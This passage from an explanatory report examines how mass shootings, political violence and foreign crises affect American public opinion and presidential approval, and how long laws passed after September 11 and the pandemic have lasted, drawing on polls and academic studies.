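### Mass shootings and opinion on guns

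In December 2012, a gunman killed twenty children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. In *Critical Events and Attitude Change*, Rogowski and Tucker (2018) used a national survey that interviewed the same people repeatedly. They found no evidence that support for gun control rose after the shooting or that people's views became more polarized. They think that when politicians are already divided over an issue, people interpret new events to fit their existing beliefs.

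A ceiling effect may also be part of the reason, since a shooting can't add much to agreement that is already broad. In 2022, Gallup found that 92% of adults, including 90% of Republicans, favoured background checks for all gun sales.

#### Do nearby shootings change minds?

Researchers using the same surveys have disagreed about whether mass shootings divide the public. Benjamin Newman and Todd Hartman first found that people who lived closer to a mass shooting were more supportive of gun control. David Barney and Brian Schaffner reanalysed the data and found no average effect, but some evidence that nearby shootings made Democrats more supportive and Republicans less so.

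Newman and Hartman (2019) replied in *Accounting for Pre-Treatment Exposure in Panel Data* that many people had lived through an earlier shooting nearby, which might have changed their minds before the survey began. Barney and Schaffner had counted 2,592 respondents as exposed to a new shooting, but 70% of them had been near another in the previous ten years. When Newman and Hartman removed people exposed in the previous five years, a new shooting raised the odds of favouring stricter laws by 27% or 41%, depending on the model.

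This result is fragile. Removing everyone exposed in the previous ten years should give a cleaner test, but in the same model it cut the estimated increase from 27% to 5%, which was indistinguishable from zero. The smaller sample had fewer than 800 exposed people, so the test could have missed a real effect.

Baxter-King (2024), in *The Effect of Real-World Events on Political Attitudes and Preference Intensity*, points out that the original analysis defined "near" loosely. The average respondent lived 84 miles from a shooting, which could have happened decades earlier. He used nearly 500,000 interviews from weekly surveys between July 2019 and January 2021, a period with ten mass shootings. Opinion on gun policy did not change appreciably, either near the shootings or nationally, but people across the country briefly cared more about the issue after two very deadly shootings on consecutive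 days. His evidence is the most convincing because he measured opinion just before and just after each shooting.

School shootings may divide the public less than other mass shootings. Frey and Kirk, in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Attitudes toward Gun Restrictions*, found that mass shootings between 1987 and 2018 generally increased support for stricter gun permits only among Democrats, but that school shootings increased it in both parties. This is hard to reconcile with the lack of change after Sandy Hook, but the studies used different survey questions, and a panel survey could miss a short-lived rise between waves.

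#### How politicians respond

Most politicians don't change sides either. Chen and Kappelman (2025), in *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, used votes on gun bills to estimate the positions of 14,585 state legislators from 2011 to 2022. They compared legislators who had a shooting in their district with those who didn't. Across 53 shootings, the average effect on voting was close to zero.

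Two Republicans who represented the Sandy Hook area in Connecticut's legislature were exceptions. One voted for the state's strict new gun law, against most of his party, and the other helped negotiate it. A Republican in California told Chen and Kappelman that party leaders had threatened that each tweet about gun control after a local shooting would add a million dollars to the cost of defending the seat. The researchers could not confirm this story.

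The parties also differ in whether they respond publicly. In a study of the 2021–2022 Congress described by NYU Tandon School of Engineering, mass shootings led Democrats to post about guns within about two days but had no such effect on Republicans. Republican-controlled state legislatures, however, were far more active on guns after mass shootings between 1990 and 2014, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Chen and Kappelman cite research showing that the direction of changes to gun laws followed party control, so a shooting could lead to stricter laws in one state and looser ones in another.

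### Political violence at home

A mob of Donald Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 to stop Congress from confirming Joe Biden's election victory. Leaders of both parties condemned the violence, but they never agreed about the rioters' claim that Biden had stolen the election. Hours after the riot, 147 Republicans in Congress voted to reject some of Biden's electoral votes. Kevin McCarthy, the Republican leader in the House, said a week later that Trump bore responsibility for the attack, but visited him in Florida before the end of the month. In May, Republican senators blocked an independent commission to investigate the attack.

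The public agreed about punishing the rioters for somewhat longer. In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Republicans who thought it important to find and prosecute them fell from 79% in March 2021 to 57% in September, while Democrats stayed at about 95%. Republican leaders had softened their position before most of that decline, as Zaller's model would predict. But two polls six months apart can't show that voters were following their leaders.

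Prominent politicians in both parties condemned the killing of Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist and ally of Trump, but politicians disagreed about who shared responsibility for it and how to remember him. A gunman killed Kirk on 10 September 2025 while he was speaking at a university in Utah. That evening, before police had identified a suspect, Trump blamed the rhetoric of the "radical left". Many Democrats saw the killing as part of a wider rise in political violence, which had included the murder of a Democratic state legislator in Minnesota three months earlier. On 19 September the House passed a resolution honouring Kirk by 310 votes to 58, with 95 Democrats in favour and all the votes against coming from Democrats.

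### Which conditions make division more likely?

| Condition | Support | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can blame the government | Well supported | Katrina, 7 October, and growing criticism as attacks repeat | John F. Kennedy's approval rose after the Bay of Pigs |
| The parties already disagree about the remedy | Well supported as a barrier to new agreement, but not as a cause of wider polarization | Mass shootings | School shootings may move both parties |
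| The attacker comes from within the country | Only suggestive | Separatist attacks, 6 January, Kirk | Norway rallied after a domestic attack, and Israelis did not rally to Netanyahu after a foreign one |
| People dispute the basic facts | Only suggestive | Madrid, 6 January, Kirk | Institutional trust rose in Madrid |

A government's responsibility for a shock may matter less than whether people can see its failure for themselves, as they could after Katrina, or hear about it from someone they trust. Bush was also president on 11 September 2001, and people could have blamed him for failing to prevent the attacks, but few leading politicians did so at first.

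Disputed facts may matter mainly because they affect blame. Spaniards argued about who had planted the bombs because the answer changed how they judged Aznar. If so, an early and credible account of what happened could prevent some division, but only if the parties accepted what it implied about who was responsible.

Most of these cases are well known because they were divisive, so they can't show how often each kind of shock divides people. Chowanietz's count avoids that problem, but it covers only political parties' reactions to terrorism.

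## Has partisan hostility ended rallies in the United States?

Partisan hostility has probably made rallies around American presidents smaller, but the evidence doesn't show that it has ended them. Of the six main foreign crises between 2011 and mid-2026, only the killing of Osama bin Laden clearly raised a president's approval, and the rise was just 6 points. But none of the six was an attack on American soil, and three happened under Donald Trump, who may be a special case.

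Nathan Gonzales made the claim most boldly in *RIP, rally 'round the flag*, a Roll Call analysis published days after the Kabul airport attack of August 2021. He called the rally effect "functionally over for the undetermined future".

The table shows approval before and after each crisis. Most figures come from Gallup, but the overall ratings for the Soleimani strike are from Marist Poll (2020). Gallup had stopped publishing approval ratings before the 2026 war began, so the overall ratings for that war are from AP-NORC's *Trump's overall approval rating is steady* (2026).

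| Crisis | Approval before | Approval after | Approval in the opposition party afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Laden killed, May 2011 | 46% | 52% | 21% |
| Soleimani killed, January 2020 | 42% | 41% | 7% |
| Kabul airport attack, August 2021 | 49% | 43% | 6% |
| Russia invades Ukraine, February 2022 | 41% | 42% | 5% |
| Strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, June 2025 | 40% | 37% | low single digits |
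| Iran war begins, February 2026 | 36% | 37% (June) | – |

### From bin Laden to Kabul

American forces killed bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, in Pakistan on 1 May 2011. Gallup's *Obama Approval Rallies Six Points to 52% After Bin Laden Death* compared the three days before the raid with the three days after it. Approval of Barack Obama rose by 12 points among Republicans and 9 among independents, and didn't change among Democrats. The ceiling effect would explain this order, but the Republican gain was small given how few Republicans already approved of Obama. In Gallup's weekly averages, Republican approval went from 10% to 21%, so Obama won over about 12% of the Republicans who had not approved of him. In September 2001, George W. Bush had won over 78% of the Democrats who had not approved of him.

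Even that gain is uncertain. Pew Research Center (2011) found Republican approval unchanged at 16% since early April, while approval among independents rose by 10 points. In Gallup's monthly figures, resistance was strongest among conservative Republicans, whose approval rose by only 2 points between April and May, compared with 6 points nationally (*Conservative Republicans Largely Abstain From Obama Rally*, 2011). By the week ending 12 June, Obama's approval was back at 46%. Gallup's *Obama Approval Rally Largely Over* links the decline to growing pessimism about the economy, on which his ratings had never improved.

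On 3 January 2020 an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, Iran's top military commander. AP-NORC's *Foreign policy attitudes following the conflict with Iran* (2020) found that more Americans approved of the strike (41%) than disapproved (30%), but Marist found no gain for Trump by mid-January. Gallup's *Trump Job Approval at Personal Best 49%* recorded a rise later that month. His approval rose 6 points among Republicans, to 94%, and 5 points among independents, but fell from 10% to 7% among Democrats.

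This rise in Trump's approval is unlikely to have been a rally. It appeared too late, and it came while the Senate was trying him after his impeachment by the House. Bill Clinton's approval also jumped when the House impeached him. Gallup mentions a new trade agreement and unusually high confidence in the economy as other possible causes.

A suicide bomber in Kabul killed 13 US service members during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan. Joe Biden's approval rating fell 6 points in both Gallup's and Marist's polls. Marist Poll's *Biden's Awful August* (2021) reports losses of 5 points among Democrats and 10 among independents, which Republican hostility can't explain. COVID-19 cases were also surging, and Biden's rating had been falling since June.

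Failures also lowered presidents' approval before the parties became so hostile to each other. Jimmy Carter's approval was 43% just before his failed attempt to rescue the hostages in Iran in April 1980 and had fallen to 31% by June, according to Michigan Public's *The longer the Iran war goes, the worse it could be* (2026).

### Ukraine: agreement without a rally

Polls differed on whether Biden gained from the Russian invasion of Ukraine. Gallup (2022) found a rise of 1 point, but Marist Poll's *Bounce for Biden Following State of the Union, March 2022* (2022) found a rise of 8 points in a week, mostly among Democrats. Marist interviewed people just after Biden's annual address to Congress, and approval of his handling of COVID-19 and the economy rose by about as much as his overall approval, so the gain looks more like a response to the speech than to the invasion. Morning Consult's *Biden's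 Approval Rating Improves After State of the Union* (2022) put approval at 41% days after the invasion and 45% after the address, which also suggests the speech was the cause. The gain was brief. Three weeks later, *Biden approval rating drops to new low of 40%, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds* (Sullivan, 2022) reported that his approval had fallen to 40%, a new low in that poll.

Americans broadly agreed on sanctions against Russia, although Biden's approval rating did not reflect this. Marist found that 83% supported sanctions, and 58% of Republicans supported them even if energy prices rose. Some Republicans also viewed Biden's handling of the war more favorably than his overall performance. Marquette Law School (2022) found that 18% of Republicans approved of his response to the invasion, while 8% approved of his performance overall.

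### The attacks on Iran

The effect of the June 2025 strikes on Trump's approval is hard to judge from Gallup's figures because he signed a large and disputed budget law on 4 July, three days before Gallup began its next poll. Asia Business Daily's *Trump's Job Approval Drops to 37%, Lowest Since Inauguration* reports that approval among independents had fallen by 7 points in a month. John Zogby Strategies (2025) polled likely voters within days of the strikes and found 45% approval, down from 48% in May. The margin of error was 3.2 points, so approval may not have fallen, but the poll shows no sign of a rally.

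The war that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026 gives a longer record. Morris, in *Why Trump hasn't received a "rally around the flag" approval bump*, put Trump's approval at 39–40% in the following weeks, unchanged since the first strikes. In AP-NORC polls, it rose one point between February and June, far too small a change to count as a gain. By early June, his approval in the Economist's tracker of YouGov polls had fallen to 35%, a new low, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's approval rating hits all-time low as Iran war squeezes economy* (2026). An agreement with Iran later that month didn't raise his approval. The Washington Examiner's *Trump low approval rating unchanged amid Iran deal* quotes two Republican senators, Bill Cassidy and Ted Cruz, attacking the agreement.

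Opinion of the war split along party lines much more than opinion of the Ukraine sanctions had. *The myth of rally round the flag* (2026), a Miami Herald commentary by Eloise Cassier, cites a May poll in which 73% of Republicans approved of Trump's handling of the conflict and 90% of Democrats disapproved. Independents disapproved by 62% to 23%. Cassier says that Democrats became more united against the war after it started, while most Republicans came to support it. She quotes Andrew Payne of Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, who thinks presidents can increasingly rally only their own side.

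Even that partisan rally faded. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Approval Hits Record Low* reports that Republican support for Trump's handling of Iran fell from 83% in early March to 68%.

### How could hostility prevent a rally?

#### Fewer people to win over

Supporters of the opposing party used to approve of presidents more often. In the polls from 1953 to 1998 that Baum analysed, an average of 36% of Republicans approved of Democratic presidents when Democrats controlled Congress, and 29% did when Republicans held at least one chamber. In Biden's first fourteen months, Gallup never found more than 12% of Republicans approving of him.

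Low support in the opposition party leaves more room for a rally, because a president with 5% support there has the other 95% left to convert. But Baum expected gains mainly from people close to changing their minds, and strong disapprovers can find reasons to dismiss whatever they hear in the president's favour. When the public is bitterly divided, few of the president's many opponents may therefore be willing to convert.

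The Marist poll taken after the Soleimani strike allows a rough estimate of how many could be won over:

1. 53% of Americans disapproved of Trump, including 41% who disapproved strongly.
2. That leaves 12% who disapproved less strongly.
3. Another 6% neither approved nor disapproved.
4. If a crisis won over all of these people and nobody else, approval would rise by $12 + 6 = 18$ points, from 41% to 59%.

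Persuading half of them would produce a 9-point rally. A rally as large as Bush's 35 points in 2001 would require many strong disapprovers to change their minds too. They might do so after a large enough attack, so 18 points isn't a true upper limit.

But strong feelings don't fully account for the missing rallies. By Brody's count, 65% of the electorate felt strongly about Clinton, for or against, in early 1998. In later polls, 71% felt strongly about Trump in January 2020 and 56% about Biden in March 2022. The figures come from different pollsters, but they suggest that opinion of Biden was less fixed than opinion of Clinton had been, and Biden still got no lasting rally from the war in Ukraine.

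#### Faster criticism

On the evening of 11 September 2001, about 150 members of Congress from both parties sang "God Bless America" on the Capitol steps. Clinton told the Associated Press that Americans should support Bush and not second-guess him. Within hours of the Kabul attack, several Republicans called for Biden to resign, as Trump had done before the attack.

Politicians were quick to criticize in earlier crises too, but John Connally in 1979 and the Democrats over Grenada in 1983 backed down when the public objected. Gonzales argues that primary voters and party leaders now often punish politicians who cooperate with the other side, which would remove the reason to back down. But Kabul is a weak test of this argument because Republicans were already attacking the withdrawal that put the troops in danger.

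#### Separate news audiences

If the parties' supporters follow different news outlets, opposition voters may never hear their leaders back the president. This may have happened with Ukraine. Many Republican senators supported much of Biden's response, but Republicans in the survey described by Good Authority still judged him almost as harshly as they judged Vladimir Putin. They may have heard less from those senators than from the Fox News host Tucker Carlson, who echoed Trump's praise of Putin.

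Trump's personal influence could explain that result just as well. In the same survey, 53% of Republicans said that Mitt Romney, their party's 2012 presidential nominee and a repeated critic of Trump, rarely or almost never acted in the national interest. The survey results don't show where respondents got their news, so the idea that separate audiences prevent rallies has less support than the other two mechanisms.

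In 2002, Baum expected changes in the media to have the opposite effect. He thought television was repackaging politics for people who usually ignored it, which would make rallies larger among the least attentive. He also expected Republican presidents to get larger rallies than Democratic ones, because Democrats were more often moderately attentive and therefore persuadable. The 2001 rally fits both expectations, but Trump's three crises don't.

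His reasoning may have depended on Republicans having more education on average, as they did in the 1990s. Many college graduates have since become Democrats. When he argued that divided government can enlarge a rally, he also assumed that opposition leaders would endorse the president in a foreign crisis. When they don't, his model and the polarization argument predict much the same thing.

### Rival explanations

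#### Rallies were usually small anyway

Gallup's 2011 report gives a median gain of 7 points in presidential approval after 48 international and domestic crises since 1950. The rally after bin Laden's death was almost typical. The other five crises fell short of the median in Gallup's polls or, for the 2026 war, AP-NORC's.

How surprising is such a run? If half of all crises bring a gain of at least 7 points, the chance that six in a row will fall short is

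$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 = \tfrac{1}{64} \approx 1.6\%$$

That is probably not good evidence of a change, because researchers tend to remember the crises that moved opinion, which makes the old crises an unfair sample. If only a quarter of comparable crises used to bring such a gain, the chance of six failures is $(3/4)^6$, or about 18%, so the recent record would not be unusual. Marist's 8-point rise after Russia's invasion would also break the run.

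#### The crises differ in kind

Comparing similar events is fairer. Gallup measured a 7-point gain for Bush when American forces captured Saddam Hussein in December 2003, one point more than Obama gained after the killing of Osama bin Laden. For Ukraine, the closest earlier case may be Clinton's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, which also left his approval unchanged. Neither comparison suggests that growing partisan hostility made much difference.

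A comparison of the Iraq and Iran wars suggests that it has. Invading Iraq raised Bush's approval rating by 13 points, but war with Iran did not raise Trump's, even though most Americans viewed Iran unfavourably.

#### The Iran war was unpopular before it started

A little over half of Americans supported the invasion of Iraq before it began, including 75% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats. In the weeks before the Iran war, only 21% of Americans favoured attacking, including 40% of Republicans, according to the University of Maryland poll that Cassier cites. Hostility to Trump can't explain why most of his own party did not express support for the war beforehand.

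The two presidents also prepared the public differently. Bush's administration campaigned for months to persuade Americans that Iraq was dangerous, partly with false claims. Trump's administration gave shifting reasons for attacking Iran. Petrol prices then rose by about a dollar a gallon within weeks, so Americans felt a cost early.

Low support beforehand probably best explains why there was no national rally in 2026. Partisan hostility better explains why Republicans then became more supportive of the war and Democrats more opposed. It is still unclear how much of the Democrats' original opposition came from distrust of Trump.

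#### Trump may be unusual

Trump has had some of the widest gaps between Republicans' and Democrats' approval of a president. Gallup measured gaps of 92 and 90 points in autumn 2020 and 89 points early in his second term. But Biden's gap reached 88 points in October 2021, so Trump isn't the only president whom the opposing party has almost totally rejected.

Recent presidents can evidently still lose support quickly. Gallup reported that Biden's overall approval fell 13 points between June and September 2021, and that Trump's fell 10 points in the first six months of his second term. Independents' views changed most in both cases. Large gains among the other party's supporters have become rare, but two presidents are too few to show whether this will last.

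### Leaders who still gained support

The rallies around governors in early 2020 show that partisan hostility doesn't prevent every cross-party rally in the United States. Partisan hostility may matter less for governors because voters connect them less closely with the national parties.

Foreign leaders can still benefit from an outside threat. Volodymyr Zelensky had lost much of his early popularity by 2021, but Ukrainians rallied behind him overwhelmingly when Russia invaded. In Canada, the governing Liberals were far behind in the polls at the start of 2025 but won the election that April, after Trump had imposed tariffs and talked of making the country an American state. They had also replaced Justin Trudeau with Mark Carney as prime minister, so their recovery can't be attributed to the threat alone.

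These cases don't contradict Seo and Horiuchi's finding that leaders generally lose support after military disputes. Ukraine was fighting for its survival, and Canadians faced a threat to their economy and independence. No American president since 2001 has faced a similar threat from a foreign enemy, so it's unclear how Americans would respond to one.

### What would a direct test look like?

All of these comparisons infer hostility from approval ratings, which don't measure affective polarization. A better test would ask the same people how they feel about the other party before a crisis and then ask about the president before and after it. For opposition supporters, a simple version is

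$$\Delta A_i = \alpha + \beta H_i + \gamma D_i + e_i$$

where $\Delta A_i$ is the change in person $i$'s approval, $H_i$ is that person's hostility to the president's party before the crisis, and $D_i$ is how strongly they already disapproved of the president. If hostility prevents people from rallying, $\beta$ should be negative: among people who disapproved equally, those who most disliked the president's party should gain least. None of the six sets of polls makes this comparison. Researchers would also need to repeat the test under presidents of both parties, because a negative $\beta$ that appeared only under Trump would point to him rather than to partisan hostility in general.

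## Do laws passed in a moment of unity survive?

Most of the major laws Congress passed after September 11 are still in force, long after the agreement behind them ended. A law stays in force unless a new majority repeals it. The exceptions are mostly powers and payments with an expiry date, which lapse if Congress doesn't renew them. Nearly all of the pandemic relief expired this way.

| Measure | House vote | Senate vote | State in 2026 |
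|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization for Use of Military Force, September 2001 | 420–1 | 98–0 | In force |
| USA PATRIOT Act, October 2001 | 357–66 | 98–1 | Mostly in force, but three surveillance powers lapsed in 2020 |
| Transportation Security Administration (TSA), November 2001 | 410–9 | Voice vote | Operating |
| Department of Homeland Security, November 2002 | 299–121 | 90–9 | Operating |
| Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, November 2002 | Voice vote | 86–11 | In force until the end of 2027 |
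| CARES Act (pandemic relief), March 2020 | Voice vote | 96–0 | Mostly expired |
| Expanded child tax credit, March 2021 | 220–211 | 50–49 | Expired in December 2021 |

A large majority vote for a law is a poor guide to how long it will last. No senator voted against the CARES Act, and most of its provisions had ended within two years.

### A war authorization with no end date

Three days after the September 11 attacks, Congress authorized the president to use force against anyone he determined had carried out or aided the attacks, or had sheltered those responsible. The authorization has no time limit and names no country. The National Constitution Center's *Looking back* notes that presidents have cited it dozens of times for operations in the Middle East, Africa, South Asia and elsewhere. In December 2025, Representatives Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, and Thomas Massie, a Republican, proposed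 repealing it. *Jayapal, Massie Lead Bipartisan Effort to Repeal 2001 AUMF, End Forever Wars* (2025), from Jayapal's office, argues that the authorization has come to cover groups with few or no links to the attackers.

Repealing the authorization has little support so far. The Senate rejected repeal by 86 to 9 in March 2023. Some of the senators who voted no wanted to write a replacement first, but Congress has never agreed on one.

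Congress did repeal two other war authorizations in December 2025, the 1991 authorization for the Gulf War and the 2002 one for the Iraq War. *Formally ending Iraq wars is a victory for the American people* (Young and Kaine, 2026) calls them the first that Congress had repealed in more than half a century. Repeal took years, although both wars were long over. Roll Call's *Congress inches toward reclaiming war powers with AUMF repeals* (2025) traces the effort to 2019, when the House added a repeal of the 2002 authorization to the annual defense bill but negotiators removed it. The House voted for repeal again in 2021, by 268 to 161, and the Senate did so in 2023, by 66 to 30, but the two chambers didn't pass the same bill until repeal became part of the 2026 defense act. Task & Purpose expected the repeals to make no practical difference to the president's power to send troops into combat,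 because the much broader 2001 authorization remained.

### The Patriot Act's repeated renewals

The Patriot Act shows more clearly how agreement declined, because Congress had to keep voting on it. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions had a sunset clause, meaning they would expire on a set date unless Congress renewed them. The percentages below are the shares of each party's voting members who were in favour.

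| Vote | House | Senate | House Republicans | House Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage, 2001 | 357–66 | 98–1 | 99% | 70% |
| First renewal, 2005–06 | 251–174 | 89–10 | 92% | 22% |
| Four-year extension, 2011 | 250–153 | 72–23 | 86% | 31% |
| USA FREEDOM Act, 2015 | 338–88 | 67–32 | 81% | 78% |
| Attempted renewal, 2020 | 278–136 | 80–16 | 68% | 67% |

Most Democratic support was gone by the first renewal. It recovered in 2015 because that year's bill restricted surveillance as well as extending it. Republican support fell at every vote, including the two under Republican presidents.

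The first renewal made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent, so Congress has never had to vote on them again. The other two kept their expiry dates. One, Section 215, let investigators get court orders for business records relevant to a national security case. The other let them keep wiretapping a target who kept changing phones. A third temporary power, from a 2004 law, allowed surveillance of suspected foreign terrorists with no known link to a group.

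In 2013 the press revealed that the National Security Agency had been using Section 215 to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*, the powers lapsed for a day in 2015, and then Congress extended them to March 2020 with new limits. The deadline gave reformers leverage because supporters needed a new law to keep the powers.

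In 2020 the powers ran out for good, although both chambers had voted to keep them:

1. On 11 March the House passed a renewal with modest reforms.
2. The powers expired on 15 March. The next day the Senate passed a 77-day extension, according to the Congressional Record (2020).
3. The House left Washington without voting on the extension, as Savage (2020), in *House Departs Without Vote to Extend Expired F.B.I. Spy Tools*, reported.
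4. In May the Senate passed the House's bill with amendments, by 80 to 16. Holland & Knight (2020) explains that it then had to go back to the House.
5. Donald Trump threatened a veto, support in the House fell apart, and its leaders dropped the bill.

At least two-thirds of each chamber had voted for some kind of renewal, but the two chambers never approved the same text. Even after the deadline, investigators could still use the powers in cases that had begun before it.

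### New agencies

The TSA took over passenger screening from private contractors during 2002. The Department of Homeland Security combined 22 agencies, including the new TSA, and its creation was more disputed than the TSA's, as the House vote shows. Neither has an expiry date. To abolish the department, Congress would have to move the Coast Guard, the border agencies and disaster relief elsewhere. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, created in the same reorganization, has since become one of the most divisive agencies in the government, but its opponents have not abolished it. Two Republican senators proposed abolishing the TSA in 2025, so far without success.

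### Agreement that grew

Support for terrorism insurance has risen since 2001. After the attacks, insurers began to exclude terrorism from their policies, so the 2002 Terrorism Risk Insurance Act required them to offer coverage to businesses and promised that the Treasury would pay part of the losses from a future attack. Businesses don't have to buy the coverage, according to InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034* (2026). The program was meant to be temporary, but according to IA Magazine's *House Passes Terrorism Insurance Reauthorization*, Congress has renewed it four times, in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019.

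| House vote | For–against | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| First House bill, November 2001 | 227–193 | 54% |
| 2005 renewal | 371–49 | 88% |
| 2007 renewal | 360–53 | 87% |
| 2015 renewal | 416–5 | 99% |
| 2019 renewal | 385–22 | 95% |
| 2026 renewal bill | 373–15 | 96% |

The first vote was close partly because the bill also limited lawsuits, which most Democrats opposed, so the rise overstates how many people changed their minds about the insurance itself. Even so, the parties have not split over the program in the quarter century since. The 2026 bill would extend it to 2034 and, starting in 2029, raise the minimum loss for an attack to qualify from $5 million to $10 million, according to the Real Estate Roundtable's *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization* (2026). The House passed the bill in June, but it still needed the Senate's approval. The American Public Power Association reports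 that 16 Republicans and 15 Democrats had cosponsored the Senate version.

Carrier Management (2026) lists insurers, reinsurers, brokers and agents among the groups that wrote to the House in support of the program before the vote, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Support for TRIA* (2026) urged members to act well before the deadline. According to the Office of Rep. Flood's *House Passes Congressman Flood’s Terrorism Risk Insurance Reauthorization Bill* (2026), the program has never had to pay a claim. Opponents therefore have little to object to, but a large attack that cost the Treasury billions might make the next renewal harder.

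### Pandemic relief

The CARES Act was meant to be temporary. Its extra $600 a week for unemployed people ended in July 2020, and its loans to small businesses ended the following year. Agreement between the parties ended almost as quickly, and no Republican in either chamber voted for the relief law that Democrats passed in March 2021.

That second law contained the expanded child tax credit, so the expansion was not a product of unity. The law raised the maximum credit for one year from $2,000 per child to $3,000, or $3,600 for a child under six, paid half of it in monthly instalments, and gave the full amount to parents who earned too little to owe income tax. The Census Bureau's broader measure of child poverty, which counts tax credits, fell to 5.2% in 2021 and rose to 12.4% in 2022, after the expansion and other relief had expired.

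Democrats couldn't extend the 2021 expansion of the child tax credit because they needed every Democratic vote in a 50–50 Senate and Joe Manchin of West Virginia refused. A smaller expansion passed the House in January 2024 by 357 to 70, but got only 48 of the 60 votes it needed to advance in the Senate. In 2025 Republicans raised the ordinary maximum credit to $2,200 per child without restoring full payments to the poorest families.

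Some pandemic measures outlived the emergency. Congress has repeatedly extended the rules that let Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, pay for remote appointments. Hospitals and doctors lobby for those rules, and patients have grown used to the appointments.

### Why some laws last

#### The ratchet

The economist Robert Higgs gave the best-known account of how emergency powers outlast emergencies in his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*. He argued that a war or depression rapidly expands government, and that afterwards government shrinks only part of the way back, like a ratchet. Officials and beneficiaries defend the new programs, and voters come to see them as normal. If government power (or spending, or staff) stands at $L_0$ before a crisis, $L_1$ at its height and $L_2$ afterwards, the share that remains is

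$$R = \frac{L_2 - L_0}{L_1 - L_0}$$

Higgs expects some, but not all, of what government adds during a crisis to remain afterward. Congress made 14 of the Patriot Act's 16 temporary provisions permanent, but almost none of the CARES Act's payments continued.

A range that wide makes the ratchet more useful as a description than as a prediction. It is also hard to test on government as a whole, which might have grown even without crises. Federal employment, for instance, rose from 1.9 million in 1950 to 3 million in 2024, but the population more than doubled, so there are now fewer federal employees per person.

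#### Beneficiaries and institutions

*Reforms at Risk* (Patashnik, 2008) examines what happened after Congress passed major reforms meant to help the general public, which usually have no powerful group behind them. According to Kelman's summary in *How to sustain reforms* (2008), such reforms last best if they change institutions or the way policy gets made. Kelman isn't a neutral reader, since he led the federal purchasing reforms that form one of the book's six case studies. Airline deregulation survived partly because Congress closed the agency that had set fares, and the airlines then reorganized around competition.

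Another of Patashnik's cases is an expansion of Medicare that Congress passed in 1988 with large majorities in both parties. The law charged older people for their own new benefits. They protested, and the House voted 360 to 66 the next year to repeal it. Patashnik told the IBM Center for The Business of Government that a reform needs a strategy for political survival as well as one for administration.

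This explains terrorism insurance and the homeland security agencies well. It explains the child tax credit less well, since the credit sent money to tens of millions of families. But those families received only six monthly payments, and no industry had built its business around the payments. Patashnik and Zelizer also discuss the limits of the idea that programs create their own supporters, with Medicare as their example of success.

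#### What predicts repeal or amendment?

Statistical studies of many laws agree that the first decade is the most dangerous. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tracked all 2,059 federal programs established between 1971 and 2003. Patashnik, describing their results to the Niskanen Center, put the chance that a young program would change or die at 4% to 5% a year. If that risk is constant, the share still unchanged after ten years is

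$$0.96^{10} \approx 66\% \quad \text{to} \quad 0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$$

So a third or more of programs would not last ten years intact. UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* reports that cuts and terminations were more common when control of Congress changed parties.

Formal repeal is rarer. In *Undoing Past Policies*, Ragusa reports that over 60 years, bills to repeal a law were less likely to pass either chamber than any other type of bill he and Nate Birkhead examined. One reason is that sponsors of a new law can add provisions to win votes, while a repeal offers members a fixed choice between the law and what came before it. The chance of repeal drops sharply after ten years.

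LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* describes data on major repeals from 1877 to 2012, which show that repeals depend heavily on which party is in power. An existing law is most at risk when a cohesive party wins a majority after a long time in opposition. After the Republicans won Congress in 1994, a one-standard-deviation increase in their cohesion roughly tripled the predicted probability of repeal (a 208% increase). Laws passed for a war were also often repealed soon after it ended. The 2001 authorization may have avoided repeal because its war has no clear end.

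Unity at passage may not protect a law, because a coalition that exists only because of an emergency may have agreed on very little else. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that Congress amended laws sooner if diverse coalitions had written them than if strong, unified coalitions had. According to a summary of Maltzman's later project on Grantome, a database of research grants, Congress also amends laws sooner if they were passed under divided government. The post-9/11 laws of autumn 2001 fit that description, since Republicans held the White House and the House while Democrats narrowly held the Senate.

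But a law can be amended and still survive. Congress has amended terrorism insurance at each renewal, and the changes helped to keep it in force. *The roots of legislative durability* (Whyman, 2016) measured survival more directly, using the lifespans of all 268,935 provisions of federal law passed between 1789 and 2012. Congress had deliberated at length on the most durable provisions, usually in several committees, and had not voted on them in the last moments of a session. It passed the Patriot Act within weeks, so by this measure the act should have been fragile too, but its permanent provisions have lasted better than that.

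### How a sunset clause works both ways

In 2001 some members of Congress would accept new surveillance powers only for a few years. The sunset clause won them over, at the price of a fight later. Consider an imaginary 100-member senate in which 60 votes are needed to pass anything:

| | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the crisis: a permanent power | 45 | 55 | Fails |
| During the crisis: the same power for four years | 75 | 25 | Passes |
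| Four years later: renewal | 55 | 45 | Fails, so the power ends |
| Four years later: repeal, if the power had been permanent | 45 | 55 | Fails, so the power stays |

Thirty senators support the power only because it is temporary. Four years later, ten of them want to keep it and twenty don't. The senators' opinions are the same in the last two rows, which differ only in what happens to the power if the Senate does nothing. Supporters of a measure should therefore accept a sunset clause only if they can't pass the measure without one.

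Scheffler (2024) studied the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, and found that Congress and the courts had since scaled back or removed several of its most important provisions. He traces this partly to concessions that helped the law pass, and calls such bargains "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs".

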